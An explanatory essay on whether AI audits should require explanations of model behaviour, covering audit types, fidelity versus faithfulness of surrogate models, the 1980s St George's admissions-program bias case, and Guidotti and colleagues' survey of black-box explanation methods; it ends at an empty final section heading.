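# Explanations of model behaviour in AI audits: the case for requiring them, Shneiderman's critique and Guidotti's survey

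## What is an AI audit, and what counts as an explanation?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against requirements set by a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own policies. Banks use AI systems to score borrowers, employers use them to sort job applications, and courts in the United States have used them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The people affected can rarely inspect these systems themselves, so they depend on auditors. Most of the systems use machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from large amounts of data. This often creates a problem that auditors of company accounts don't face, because even the developers may be unable to say why a system gave a particular answer. Researchers have spent years building methods to explain such answers, but it is much less clear whether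 an audit needs an explanation.

Auditing is far older than AI. The word comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to issue audited accounts to investors. Social scientists later used the word for a kind of field experiment. In one example Mökander describes, researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés that were similar except for the names. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back than those with black-sounding names, a result the researchers found without knowing any employer's reasons. AI auditors draw on both practices when they inspect records, as accountants do, or submit test cases and observe the results, as the experimenters did.

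The international ISO standards, as reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of gathering objective evidence and judging from it how far something meets set criteria. The criteria must therefore exist beforehand, and the auditors must not be responsible for what they examine. Mökander asks the same of AI audits, including those that a company's own staff carry out. In practice, people use the word much more loosely, for many different kinds of evaluation, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes. That paper reserves effective external audits for those that end in a determination, such as pass or fail, on which others can act. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish two activities within an audit: verification, which confirms whether a particular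 claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation.

### Kinds of audit

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Auditors could examine the bank's procedures, checking who approved the model, what data went into it, whether anyone tested it before launch and where complaints go. They could examine the model itself, either by feeding it applications and studying the results or by inspecting its workings. They could also examine the model's effects, checking whom the bank has turned down and whether refusals fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

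Mökander calls audits of procedures "process-oriented" and audits of the system "technology-oriented". He argues that a good audit combines the two, since testing can reveal discrimination and reviewing the company's procedures can reveal where it came from. He also reports a finer division, in which code audits review the source code, impact audits investigate the effects of the outputs, and functionality audits examine the rationale behind decisions. An explanation of the model is most directly relevant to a functionality audit. It may help with the other two kinds, but their definitions do not require it.

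Audits also differ in who performs them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) sets out a common scheme in which the developer's own staff conduct first-party audits, contractors such as consulting firms conduct second-party audits, and organisations with no contractual tie to the developer conduct third-party audits. The first kind is internal and the other two are external. Brundage and colleagues, however, call an auditor "third-party" even where the developer grants access under contract and pays for the audit, which this scheme would class as second-party. Internal auditors know the system best and can get faults fixed before release, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that internal findings are rarely shared outside the organisation and that outsiders put little trust in them.

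The bank might commission an audit to catch problems before a regulator or a newspaper does, or a law might require one. New York City, for instance, bars employers from using AI in hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested the system for bias within the past year. Some auditors work without a commission. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists and specialised law firms alongside regulators among those who already scrutinise algorithms from outside, often without the company's help. These outsiders get less access than auditors whom the company selects and pays, but *Outsider Oversight* points to clear precedents in other industries for such ties compromising auditors' judgement. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait out a cooling-off period before moving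 between audit work and the industry, in either direction.

At the end of an audit, the client receives a report. Brundage and colleagues want it to state the audit's scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them, any recommendations, and how much assurance the work can support. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they have checked enough to rule out material deception, which nobody can yet do in practice. The board would receive the full report, and the public might receive a redacted version. A report can also become outdated within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. In *Towards algorithm auditing*, Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024) describe how, after an audit, the company may repair the faults, someone may declare that the system conforms to the standard, and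 a certificate or an insurance policy may rest on that declaration.

### Auditability and accountability

Auditability is the property of a system and its surroundings that makes an audit possible. It requires documentation, logs and data that an outsider can trace to its source. If the bank kept no record of which version of the model refused the woman's loan, no auditor could reconstruct the decision. Verma and colleagues take a middle position on whether auditability requires explainability. By their definition, a system can be auditable even if no one can explain it, but they add that explainability helps and that its absence is a serious barrier to auditing complex models.

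Accountability requires more than either. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the bank, the forum could be a regulator or a court. An audit can give such a forum information, but it doesn't make the bank accountable if nobody with power over the bank reads the report.

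In Bovens's scheme, an explanation is the account people owe for their conduct, which is broader than the term's meaning in computer science. The bank's managers could justify their choice of model, their tests and their appeals procedure without knowing why the model refused this particular applicant. Busuioc doubts that public bodies can separate the two kinds of explanation so sharply. She argues that officials who cannot understand a system will struggle to oversee it or to account to citizens for what they did based on its output, so she urges governments to prefer models that people can understand.

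### Explanations of a model

Much of the vocabulary for explaining models appears in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues at the University of Pisa and the Italian research institute ISTI-CNR. They collected methods from several research communities and classified them by the problem each solves, the form of explanation it gives, and the kinds of model and data it works on.

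They define an explanation as an interface between a person and a decision-maker that must be both an accurate stand-in for the decision-maker and comprehensible to the person. These requirements are in tension. A printout of every calculation behind the refused loan would be perfectly accurate, but the applicant couldn't understand it. "Your credit profile was insufficient" is easy to read, but it might fit any refusal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the older idea in the philosophy of science that an explanation answers a "why" question, such as the applicant's question of why the loan was refused.

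A black box is a model whose internal logic observers cannot see, because it is secret, or cannot understand, because it is complex. A bank can keep even a simple scoring formula confidential. A neural network is built from many layers of small calculations with millions or billions of learned numbers, and people may not understand it even if they have every one of those numbers. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Guidotti and colleagues name the types that researchers generally accept as interpretable: decision trees, which work through a branching series of tests; rules of the form "if this, then that"; and linear models, which add up weighted factors. Even these models are harder to follow when they are large. A clerk could find the reason for a refusal on a card with five rules, but not in a tree with a thousand branches.

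For a black box, people have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the fact for a model that was not designed for people to read. A common technique is to train a second, simple model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the black box, and then take the explanation from the surrogate.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, for example that the bank's system refuses most people whose debt repayments exceed 40% of their income, unless they have been customers for ten years. A local explanation covers one decision, for example that the system refused this applicant because her repayments came to 46% of her income and she had been a customer for only three years. The applicant wants the local explanation, but an auditor who must judge many thousands of decisions would usually want the global one as well, because the reasons for individual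 decisions may each sound reasonable even when the overall policy is bad.

Both kinds can be wrong about the model by lacking fidelity or faithfulness. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the black box. If the two agree on 960 of 1,000 loan applications, fidelity is 96%. Accuracy, by contrast, is how often a model is right about the world, for instance about who will repay. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. For example, a surrogate might refuse people with low incomes, while the bank's model refuses people from certain postcodes. If most low earners in the area live in those postcodes, the two will agree on nearly every application. The surrogate then has high fidelity but gives a false reason. For an auditor who suspects discrimination, the difference between income and postcode could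 decide the case.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction in different terms. "Behavioural faithfulness" requires only that the explanation produce the same outputs as the model, while "explanatory faithfulness" requires that its steps match the steps inside the model. Many authors do not make this distinction. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), for example, uses both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for how well an explanation captures a model's behaviour. A company that reports a "faithful" explanation may therefore have shown only that the explanation's outputs match the model's.

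Fidelity is easy to measure by counting the matches between the two sets of outputs, but faithfulness is harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem: researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how right an explanation sounds to a human reader. A plausible explanation can still miss what drove the output.

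### What the auditor can open

With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs to the model and study the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes this as including access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer), and the freedom to train the model further and see what changes. The paper uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to documents, training data and the company's own test results, which an audit of procedures would need whatever its access to the model. Many partial arrangements fall between black-box and white-box access, and Koshiyama and colleagues distinguish seven levels in all.

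"Black-box access" describes the auditor's position, while "black box" describes the model. A large neural network is still a black box to an auditor with full white-box access because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, researchers can know every weight in a network and calculate its response to any input without understanding how it works. An auditor can also produce an explanation of some sort without white-box access. Queries alone are enough to train a surrogate, although Casper and colleagues consider explanations from black-box methods often unreliable. Black-box access does provide evidence of behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor should have, because the answers come from the system under audit and show how it would act in use.

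### Three possible roles for an explanation

Ben Shneiderman, a pioneer of human-computer interaction at the University of Maryland, approached these problems from the perspective of safety. He called for independent oversight of algorithms in *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (2016), two years before the Pisa survey. In a 2021 viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, he recommended external audits and audit trails (records of what a system did that others can examine later), and proposed comprehensible user interfaces as a complement to explanations.

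Shneiderman and Guidotti's group were not answering each other, and a company with enough money could follow both, but an auditor with limited time and access has to choose what to insist on. Guidotti and colleagues would accept any black box whose output has no important consequences, such as a program that checks whether a photograph contains a cat, but a loan decision matters to the applicant. An auditor could treat an explanation as a condition of a sound audit, as one kind of evidence among several, or as dispensable. If it is a condition, an auditor who cannot find out why a bank's model refuses applicants must withhold approval, however good its error rates look. If it is one kind of evidence, the auditor weighs it against test results and records, and has to consider how faithful it is to the model. If it is dispensable, tests and records are enough, and the effort of producing explanations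 should go into those instead.

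## Why would an auditor need explanations?

Four separate arguments support the view that a sound audit requires an explanation. An admissions program that a London medical school used in the 1980s is relevant to all four, and it was simple enough for people to understand fully.

### The admissions program at St George's

Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School, wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. The school received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places a year and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) described the program in *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Franglen studied the selection panel's choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings correlated 90–95% with the panel's. By 1982 it did all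 the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and birthplace. The program gave women and applicants from ethnic minorities worse scores, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview for this reason alone.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found the fault in November 1986. Collier (2020) recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that he had noticed a handwritten number on applicants' forms and had written to the dean four times to ask how the school chose its students. He got one reply, which did not address his concerns, and the dean told him in a corridor that he would not understand the program. Then he happened to pass an open office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on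 the screen. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, so the first entry would lead to an interview and the second to a rejection. Evans added that the program penalised applicants much more heavily for ethnicity than for sex.

The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the law on racial discrimination. The Commission found the school guilty. The school accepted the finding and revised its procedures, according to *St. George's medical school*, an extract from Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. Collier gave the two scores from memory 34 years later, but the 1988 editorial matches his account of what the program did.

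Some people at the school had known all along. Evans had warned his manager in 1984, who told him to keep the matter confidential. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. But many of the staff who took part in selection did not know what the program contained. The Commission recommended that everyone involved in selecting people with a computer program should find out what is in it, an early form of the requirement for explanations.

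### A model can pass its tests for the wrong reason

Auditors can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive. If a loan application has 20 fields and each can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible applications, and a million tests cover one in 100 trillion of them. A model could pass all million tests for a bad reason and fail later, like the image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An auditor who knew that a bank's model relied on postcodes could foresee trouble if the bank expanded to a new city, before anyone there had applied.

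*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. A good result under one kind of change does not carry over to another, so a classifier that works on noisy images may still fail in fog. Mathematical proof could in principle cover the untested inputs, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) reported that exact proofs of robustness took too much computation for all but the smallest real tasks.

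However, auditors don't need to test every possible input to estimate how often a model makes errors. If they draw 3,000 applications at random from those the bank actually receives, establish the right answer to each, and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%, however many other applications are conceivable. This estimate becomes less reliable if new kinds of people apply or there is a recession. A low overall error rate can also hide a high one in a small group. This argument for explanations therefore depends on the model being used on cases unlike those in the sample.

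In such cases an explanation may do no better than the tests. If auditors build a surrogate by querying the model, they know how closely it matches the model only on the cases they tried. Testers can also search for failures. Brundage and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing, in which a program learns by trial and error to find the most likely way for a system to fail in a given scenario. In 2020, engineers were using it to validate software that prevents aircraft collisions. The argument works best for an interpretable model, because an auditor can see from its rules what they imply for an untested case.

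### A repair depends on the cause

If the bank's model wrongly refuses many young applicants, its training data may contain too few young borrowers or wrong labels on their records, or the model may have picked up a pattern that has nothing to do with repayment. More data would help with a shortage but could leave the irrelevant pattern in place. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want auditors to look for the source of a weakness as well as measure it. The causes they list include misleading patterns, unstable features and memorised examples in the model, and sampling, labelling and processing errors in the data.

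Engineers can often repair a system without a diagnosis. They can retrain the model or send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, then test again. They would have to test again even with a diagnosis, since it may be wrong. It is also debatable whether repair is the auditor's job. A vehicle inspector can fail a car's brakes without working out what is wrong with them, and one practitioner in Owotogbe and colleagues' survey warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering."

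The cause may also lie outside the model. At St George's, Evans could say which factors raised a woman's score and so hurt her chances, and Franglen could have deleted them. But the program had copied the selection panel, so the same bias would have returned if the school had handed the work back to the panel. The program's weights did not show that they were based on the panel's decisions, so someone had to know how Franglen had arrived at them.

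### Some rules concern reasons

A rule may forbid a bank from refusing people because of a protected trait, such as ethnicity or sex, or because of a proxy for it, such as surname. Two models could then refuse exactly the same applicants while only one broke the rule. An outcome test, which checks only outputs such as refusal rates by group, could not distinguish them. This argument ties explanations most closely to the auditor's verdict, because the auditor has to judge the reasons for the refusals as well as the refusals themselves.

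A better outcome test might have exposed the bias at St George's without any explanation, although the school's record seems to support requiring one. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, and it admitted a higher proportion of ethnic minority students than most medical schools in London, so an auditor who compared those figures would have passed it. But as Lowry and Macpherson pointed out, the share of minority students means little without their share of the applicants, and the national application form did not record ethnicity. The school could still have roughly compared interview rates between ethnic groups, since it had inferred an ethnicity for each applicant to run the program.

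Collier didn't need to understand the program either. He had Evans change two entries and hold the rest constant, and he compared the scores. An auditor with black-box access could do the same for thousands of applications. The result is itself a simple explanation, close to what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. So the auditor does have to learn what drives the decisions, but may be able to do it by experiment, without examining the model's internals.

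Stand-ins for ethnicity are harder to find. If the bank's model has no field for ethnicity, the auditor must guess which other inputs carry the same information, and an explanation that ranks postcode highly would suggest one to investigate. It would not show whether the bank uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity or for something it may legitimately consider, such as property values. This argument for explanations does not apply where a rule concerns a policy's effect on a group, whatever the reasons behind the policy.

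### People need grounds to contest a decision

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats explainability as a matter of procedural justice: people affected by a decision must be able to know the main reasons for it. The refused applicant can send proof if she learns that the bank counted a debt she has already repaid. Without a reason, she can only ask the bank to look again. Rejected applicants to St George's had even less information than Collier, who worked there and still could not find out what the number on the forms meant. After the inquiry, the school tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three.

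But this argument shows only that the applicant needs an explanation. The auditor would check that the bank gives reasons and that they are correct. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* itself calls for different explanations for developers, supervisory bodies and the people affected. An explanation that helps an applicant may be of little use to an auditor, and vice versa. For example, a woman who learned why St George's had scored her at 37 might have had grounds for a complaint, but she could not have seen how many others the program had turned away.

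An appeal can also succeed without an explanation of the model, if the bank gives a human reviewer the authority to decide the case afresh. A false reason may be worse than none, because an applicant who argues about her income when the model used her postcode will waste her appeal. The same paper warns that post-hoc explanations can lead to overconfidence.

### A forecast from 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, written by a large group from AI companies, universities and research institutes, covers ways to check what developers claim about their systems. One of these is interpretability, which the group used to mean understanding how and why a model works. The group expected interpretability to become, in the longer term, a key component of audits wherever AI could harm people's rights or welfare. They also expected that some uses of AI would go ahead only if auditors could gain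 "adequate intuition" about the model's behaviour, and wrote that this was already the case in regulated fields such as finance.

"Adequate intuition" is a loose standard for deciding whether to approve or block a system, and the group offered no way to measure it. They acknowledged that researchers disagreed about what interpretability meant.

They also did not think every model had to be interpretable. They thought interpretability mattered more in sensitive fields such as healthcare, or where people needed to know what they could do about a decision, as with bank loans. A model needed it less if it had performed well for long enough, or if making it interpretable would have other drawbacks, such as a loss of privacy. The exception for a good record is reasonable if conditions stay the same and the record measures the right thing. The program at St George's also had a good record, but that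 record measured its agreement with a biased panel.

Brundage and colleagues also had a reservation about the explanations themselves. In 2020, they said an explanation method must give its users enough insight and be faithful to the model. Researchers had mostly checked insight by surveying people. To check faithfulness, they had no correct answer to compare an explanation with, since anyone who could reliably predict the model's behaviour would not need the method. Brundage and colleagues warned that misleading explanations could create "unjustified trust". For an auditor, that could be worse than having no explanation, because an auditor without one has reason to keep testing. Their research recommendations included work on models that developers constrain to be interpretable from the start.

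### The requirement in 2025 and 2026

More recent authors differ in how firmly they state the requirement, sometimes within one paper. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) call explanations vital to auditability, but earlier in the paper they say only that auditability "may require" them. They want a list of explainability checks for each high-risk use of AI. They also distinguish explanations by depth, from a list of the most influential variables to a full account of cause and effect. They concede that providing the right explanation for each audience is still far from being achieved.

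In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues asked for access to model internals in proportion to the assurance an audit is meant to provide. An auditor must still turn that access into evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) stresses that someone must validate the output of a tool for inspecting a model's internals before an auditor relies on it, even if the output is readable.

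*Follow the Norm* (2026) is more accepting and proposes that auditors use the reasons an AI system gives for its own actions, even if the system produced them after the fact. Auditors would judge the system by the explanation it offers, as Bovens's forum judges an actor. The paper presents this as a method for auditing and does not claim that the system is morally responsible. The comparison has a weakness, however, because a model, unlike a manager, cannot face consequences for giving a false account. Stated reasons may show which values a system expresses, but an auditor who needs to know what caused a decision cannot rely on them alone.

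In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues were more specific about what explanations can prove. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier studies. One is that a model's behaviour, decision logic and failures should be "explainable enough to support the audit". Auditors should use explanation methods only where these help answer the question at hand, and should state what the methods can and cannot show. Because explanations can be unstable or misleading, auditors should not treat them as proof of what caused a failure, and should support any claim about the cause with tests. If an explanation suggests that the bank's model relies on postcodes, for example, the auditor could change only the postcode and see whether the decision changes, much as Collier did with sex and ethnicity.

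Owotogbe and colleagues also asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements. About 80% agreed that audits should support explainability, and 84% agreed that audits should identify the sources of failure within the model. These figures are weak evidence of what experienced auditors think, because around four-fifths of the respondents had three years' experience or less in assessing or auditing robustness, and only 42 reported having taken part in such an audit or assessment. No one has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in a real audit.

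## What does the survey by Guidotti and colleagues offer an auditor?

An auditor who decides to seek an explanation can use the survey by Guidotti and colleagues to find a method that suits the question. They designed it so that a reader who knows the problem, the type of black box and the form of explanation wanted can look up the methods that fit. The survey dates from August 2018 and mostly covers methods for models that assign each record to a class, such as "will repay" or "will default". Its four summary tables hold 77 entries, with three methods listed twice.

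The survey's tables record whether each paper shows an example of an explanation and whether its code and data are public, but not whether the explanations were correct or helped anyone. An auditor can therefore use the survey to find methods for a given question, but would need other evidence to decide which to trust.

### The four problems

In the survey's notation, b is the black box, x is one record, such as a loan application, b(x) is the decision on that record, and c is a predictor that people can understand. The survey's definition of a black box covers a single learned model, a set of rules written by experts, or any mixture of algorithmic and human processing. An auditor could therefore treat the bank's whole procedure as b, including a fixed rule that rejects everyone under 21 before the application reaches the model.

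The model explanation problem is to explain the whole black box. Given b and a set of records X, the task is to derive a human-readable global predictor, c_g, that imitates b. The explanation may be c_g itself, such as a decision tree, or a summary of it for readers with less background, such as a list of the inputs that matter most. X can be anything from the bank's training data to an empty set, because many methods generate their own records and run b on them.

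The outcome explanation problem concerns a single decision. Given b and one record x, the task is to build a local predictor, c_l, and draw from it the reason for b(x). For the woman the bank refused, c_l could be a small decision tree trained on applications similar to hers. The explanation would be the path her application takes through the tree. It doesn't matter if c_l is wrong about very different applicants.

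The model inspection problem is to represent some property of b, in a picture or in words, given b and a set of records X. Unlike model explanation, inspection does not require a readable imitation of the whole model. An auditor might plot how the chance of refusal changes with age, or look for the parts of a neural network that are responsible for a certain decision. Collier's experiment at St George's was a small-scale example of inspection.

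In the transparent box design problem, the task is to learn an interpretable predictor c directly from training data D, without starting from a black box. D contains past records and the correct answer for each. The survey lists ten methods for this problem, seven of which produce rules.

The methods do not fit the survey's categories as neatly as the definitions suggest. Guidotti and colleagues list one method under both model and outcome explanation, and two under both outcome explanation and inspection. Six of the 25 methods under model explanation give the importance of each input. A ranking with postcode at the top makes no decisions, so an auditor cannot check it by comparing its decisions with the bank's.

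### Matching the problems to an audit

Guidotti and colleagues use "auditing" as another word for inspecting a model, and they did not write for auditors who check a system against set requirements. The auditing method they list, by Philip Adler and colleagues (2016), obscures the inputs one after another and shows how accuracy changes. The table below applies the survey's four problems to an audit of the bank's model. The questions and matches in it are not from the survey.

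| Auditor's question | Problem in the survey | Given | To find |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what general policy does the model refuse people? | Model explanation | b and applications X | A readable model c_g that imitates b |
| Why did the model refuse this applicant? | Outcome explanation | b and her application x | A readable model c_l for cases like hers, and a reason drawn from it |
| How does the decision depend on postcode? | Model inspection | b and applications X | A plot, number or text that shows this property |
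| Could a readable model predict repayment as well? | Transparent box design | Past loans and their outcomes D | A new readable model c |

Which row applies depends on the wording of the requirement. If a rule forbids the bank to rely on one particular input, inspection can check for that directly. A global surrogate would be less direct, because it has to approximate everything the model does and might leave out an input that affects only a few applicants. If the bank's policy as a whole must be reasonable, inspecting one input at a time could miss a combination, such as a rule that penalises only young people who rent.

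The last row mainly concerns the developer, since auditors who design the bank's new model could not later audit it independently. An auditor could still train a readable model for comparison. If ten rules predict repayment almost as well as the bank's neural network, the bank has less reason to use a model that nobody can follow. But the auditor needs the training data, D, to make this comparison, and the survey notes that people trying to explain a black box usually do not have it.

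### Fidelity and accuracy

The survey uses two measures, and both are simple counts over a set of N test records. If y is the correct answer for record x, then:

- accuracy of b = (number of records where b(x) = y) / N
- fidelity of c = (number of records where c(x) = b(x)) / N

The accuracy of c is counted the same way as the accuracy of b, with c(x) in place of b(x). Fidelity is, in effect, accuracy measured with the black box's decisions as the correct answers.

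Fidelity can be high while accuracy is low. Suppose the bank's model is right about 700 of 1,000 borrowers, and a surrogate agrees with the model on 960 of the 1,000, a fidelity of 96%. The two disagree on only 40 borrowers, so the surrogate's accuracy must be within 4 percentage points of the model's 70%, between 66% and 74%. In general, the two accuracies cannot differ by more than 1 minus the fidelity. An auditor needs a close copy of the model even when the model is inaccurate, because the copy repeats the mistakes that the audit is meant to find.

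The reverse can happen if someone trains a readable model on what borrowers actually did. Suppose it is right about 950 of the same 1,000 people. The bank's model is wrong about 300 of them and the readable model about 50, so the two must disagree on at least 250. The readable model's accuracy is 95%, but its fidelity is at most 75%. The bank would do well to use it for lending decisions, but it doesn't accurately describe how the bank makes them now.

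Equal accuracy also does not show that two models make the same decisions. If each is right about 90% of people but they are wrong about different people, they agree on only 80%. So if a bank shows an auditor a short list of rules that is as accurate as its neural network, the two may still refuse different applicants.

An auditor can calculate fidelity without knowing the correct answers. For example, a bank rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so nobody can measure the model's accuracy on them directly. But the auditor can still check whether a surrogate would have refused them too.

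A single percentage can also mislead when one of the decisions is rare. If the bank refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everyone has a fidelity of 95% and explains none of the refusals. The survey mentions finer measures, such as precision and recall, that can replace the simple count. Recall here is the share of the bank's refusals that the surrogate also refuses, which would be zero. Fidelity may also differ between groups of applicants. The survey sets no minimum for any of these measures, so an auditor who relies on a surrogate has to choose a threshold and defend it.

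### Choosing a form of explanation

Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by the problem they address, the form of explanation, the type of black box and the type of data. They distinguish eight forms of explanation. Decision trees, rules and feature importance are the most familiar. A saliency mask highlights the parts of an image or text that mattered most to the decision. Sensitivity analysis and partial dependence plots show how the output varies with the inputs. A prototype is a typical example that represents a group of similar cases. In activation maximisation, researchers search for the inputs that most strongly activate a chosen part of a neural network.

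The form of an explanation affects how an auditor can quote it. In a decision tree, each application ends at exactly one leaf, so each refusal has one path to quote. Unordered rules can conflict, with one accepting an applicant and another refusing her, so the model needs a way to choose between them. An ordered list avoids this by applying the first rule that fits, but the meaning of each rule then depends on the ones before it. If rule 9 is "refuse if the applicant rents", an auditor who quotes it has to add that it applies only to people whom rules 1 to 8 did not cover. Linear models that fit the data poorly may give weight to spurious inputs that are hard to interpret.

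Guidotti and colleagues also recommend looking at the exceptions to an explanation, such as cases that satisfy a rule but got the opposite result. They say researchers rarely do this, although it can reveal more than the explanation itself. This is useful advice for an audit. If, under a surrogate rule, the bank refuses people whose repayments exceed 40% of their income, but it actually accepted 30 such people, the auditor should find out who they are. They might all be long-standing customers, or the model might be using an input the auditor doesn't know about.

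### Which models and data the methods cover

Guidotti and colleagues call a method generalizable if it only sends inputs to the black box and observes the outputs. Such a method needs only black-box access and works on any type of model, even if its inventors designed it only for neural networks. Other methods use the model's internals, so they require white-box access and suit only the type of model they were built for. Of the 22 methods for outcome explanation, 13 are for neural networks and seven are for any black box. Guidotti and colleagues classify none of the methods that explain a deep network's decision with a saliency mask as generalizable, so an auditor who can only query an image classifier would have to rule those out.

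The survey's coverage also depends heavily on the type of data. All but one of the 25 methods for model explanation work only on tabular data, which are records with the same set of fields, such as loan applications. Half of the 22 methods for outcome explanation are for images. The survey would therefore serve an auditor of the bank's model well. An auditor of a program that reads X-rays could find many methods that highlight part of a single scan, but almost none that describe how the program treats scans in general.

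Text gets even less attention, with only two entries in all four tables devoted to it alone. The definitions also assume outputs that people can compare directly, such as classes or numbers. Counting matches makes sense when the answer is "refuse" or "accept", but much less sense when a system writes paragraphs, because two texts with the same meaning rarely match word for word.

By 2018 research was shifting towards explanations of single decisions, which suit a refused applicant better than an auditor. Guidotti and colleagues thought these were becoming the most studied kind. Their published survey lists 22 methods for such explanations (which it calls "outcome explanation"), up from seven in an earlier preprint, although some of the additions were older methods that the preprint had left out.

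### The reader's time and expertise

The survey names three dimensions of interpretability: whether an explanation is global or local, how much time the user has, and how much expertise the user has. In a disaster, a simple explanation is better because someone has to act on it at once, whereas someone processing a loan might prefer a longer, more complete one. Specialists may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model to a smaller one. An auditor usually has more time and expertise than an applicant.

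Researchers had done little to test any of this. In the published survey, Guidotti and colleagues found only a few experiments that measured how long people need to understand an explanation, and they cite two works. In the preprint, they had said there were none. Only a few works took users' expertise into account.

Researchers usually estimated how hard an explanation is to understand from the size of the model, by counting the levels of a tree, the conditions in a set of rules or the non-zero weights in a linear model. These counts are easy to make, but they can mislead. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no tests can have 1,024 leaves, too many for an auditor to review one by one, yet a clerk needs only ten tests to find the reason for one refusal. In an ordered list of 40 rules, the first rule may decide one applicant's case and the last rule another's. Guidotti and colleagues describe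 the average number of conditions checked per case as a fairer measure for such lists, but they add that it measures the explanation more than the model. They also consider it very subjective to say whether a tree is more complex than an equivalent set of rules.

An auditor therefore can't assume that the bank's board will understand a report because its tree is short. A simple check would be to give board members the tree and a few new applications and ask what the model would decide.

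### Questions to settle before choosing a method

Guidotti and colleagues set aside two questions because they found too little research on them. An auditor from outside the bank has to answer both before picking a method from the tables.

Many of the methods in the survey depend on querying the black box at will, but an auditor may have only a fixed set of past decisions. Trepan, for example, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, builds a decision tree that imitates a neural network, and it can query the network on as many new cases as it needs at each branch. Without queries, the auditor soon runs short of data. If an auditor has 5,000 past decisions and trains a tree with 1,000 leaves, each leaf rests on five cases on average. The auditor also cannot repeat Collier's experiment, because the records may not contain two applicants who differ only in sex. Past decisions can show that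 the bank refuses more people from one postcode, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the postcode was the cause.

The auditor also may not know every input the model uses, though the methods in the survey generally assume that the inputs are known. Guidotti and colleagues point out that a system may link the information people provide to data from other sources. The bank might add purchased data on applicants' shopping habits. A surrogate built only from the application form would then lack one of the model's inputs. Its fidelity might drop, and the auditor would at least have a warning. But if shopping habits are closely related to postcode, fidelity could stay high while postcode appears in the surrogate as the reason for decisions the model based on shopping habits.

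Guidotti and colleagues suggest that visible inputs might be used to infer hidden ones, so an explanation could attribute the hidden inputs' influence to the visible ones. This may help a researcher who wants a complete explanation, but it is risky for an auditor, whose report would then discuss postcodes and omit the purchased data, even if the bank had no right to use that data. The auditor needs a list of every data source from the bank's documents or code, and no explanation method in the survey can replace that list.

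Guidotti and colleagues conclude that researchers had not agreed on what an explanation is. Some offered rules, while others offered a decision tree or a typical example. The survey calls for a common formal definition and for agreement on the properties an explanation should guarantee, such as soundness, completeness, compactness and comprehensibility. It also reports that no work had seriously addressed how to measure comprehensibility. An auditor in 2018 could therefore use the survey to name the kind of explanation a bank had supplied and to calculate the fidelity of a surrogate, but had no accepted standard for deciding whether the explanation was good enough.

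### What later surveys changed

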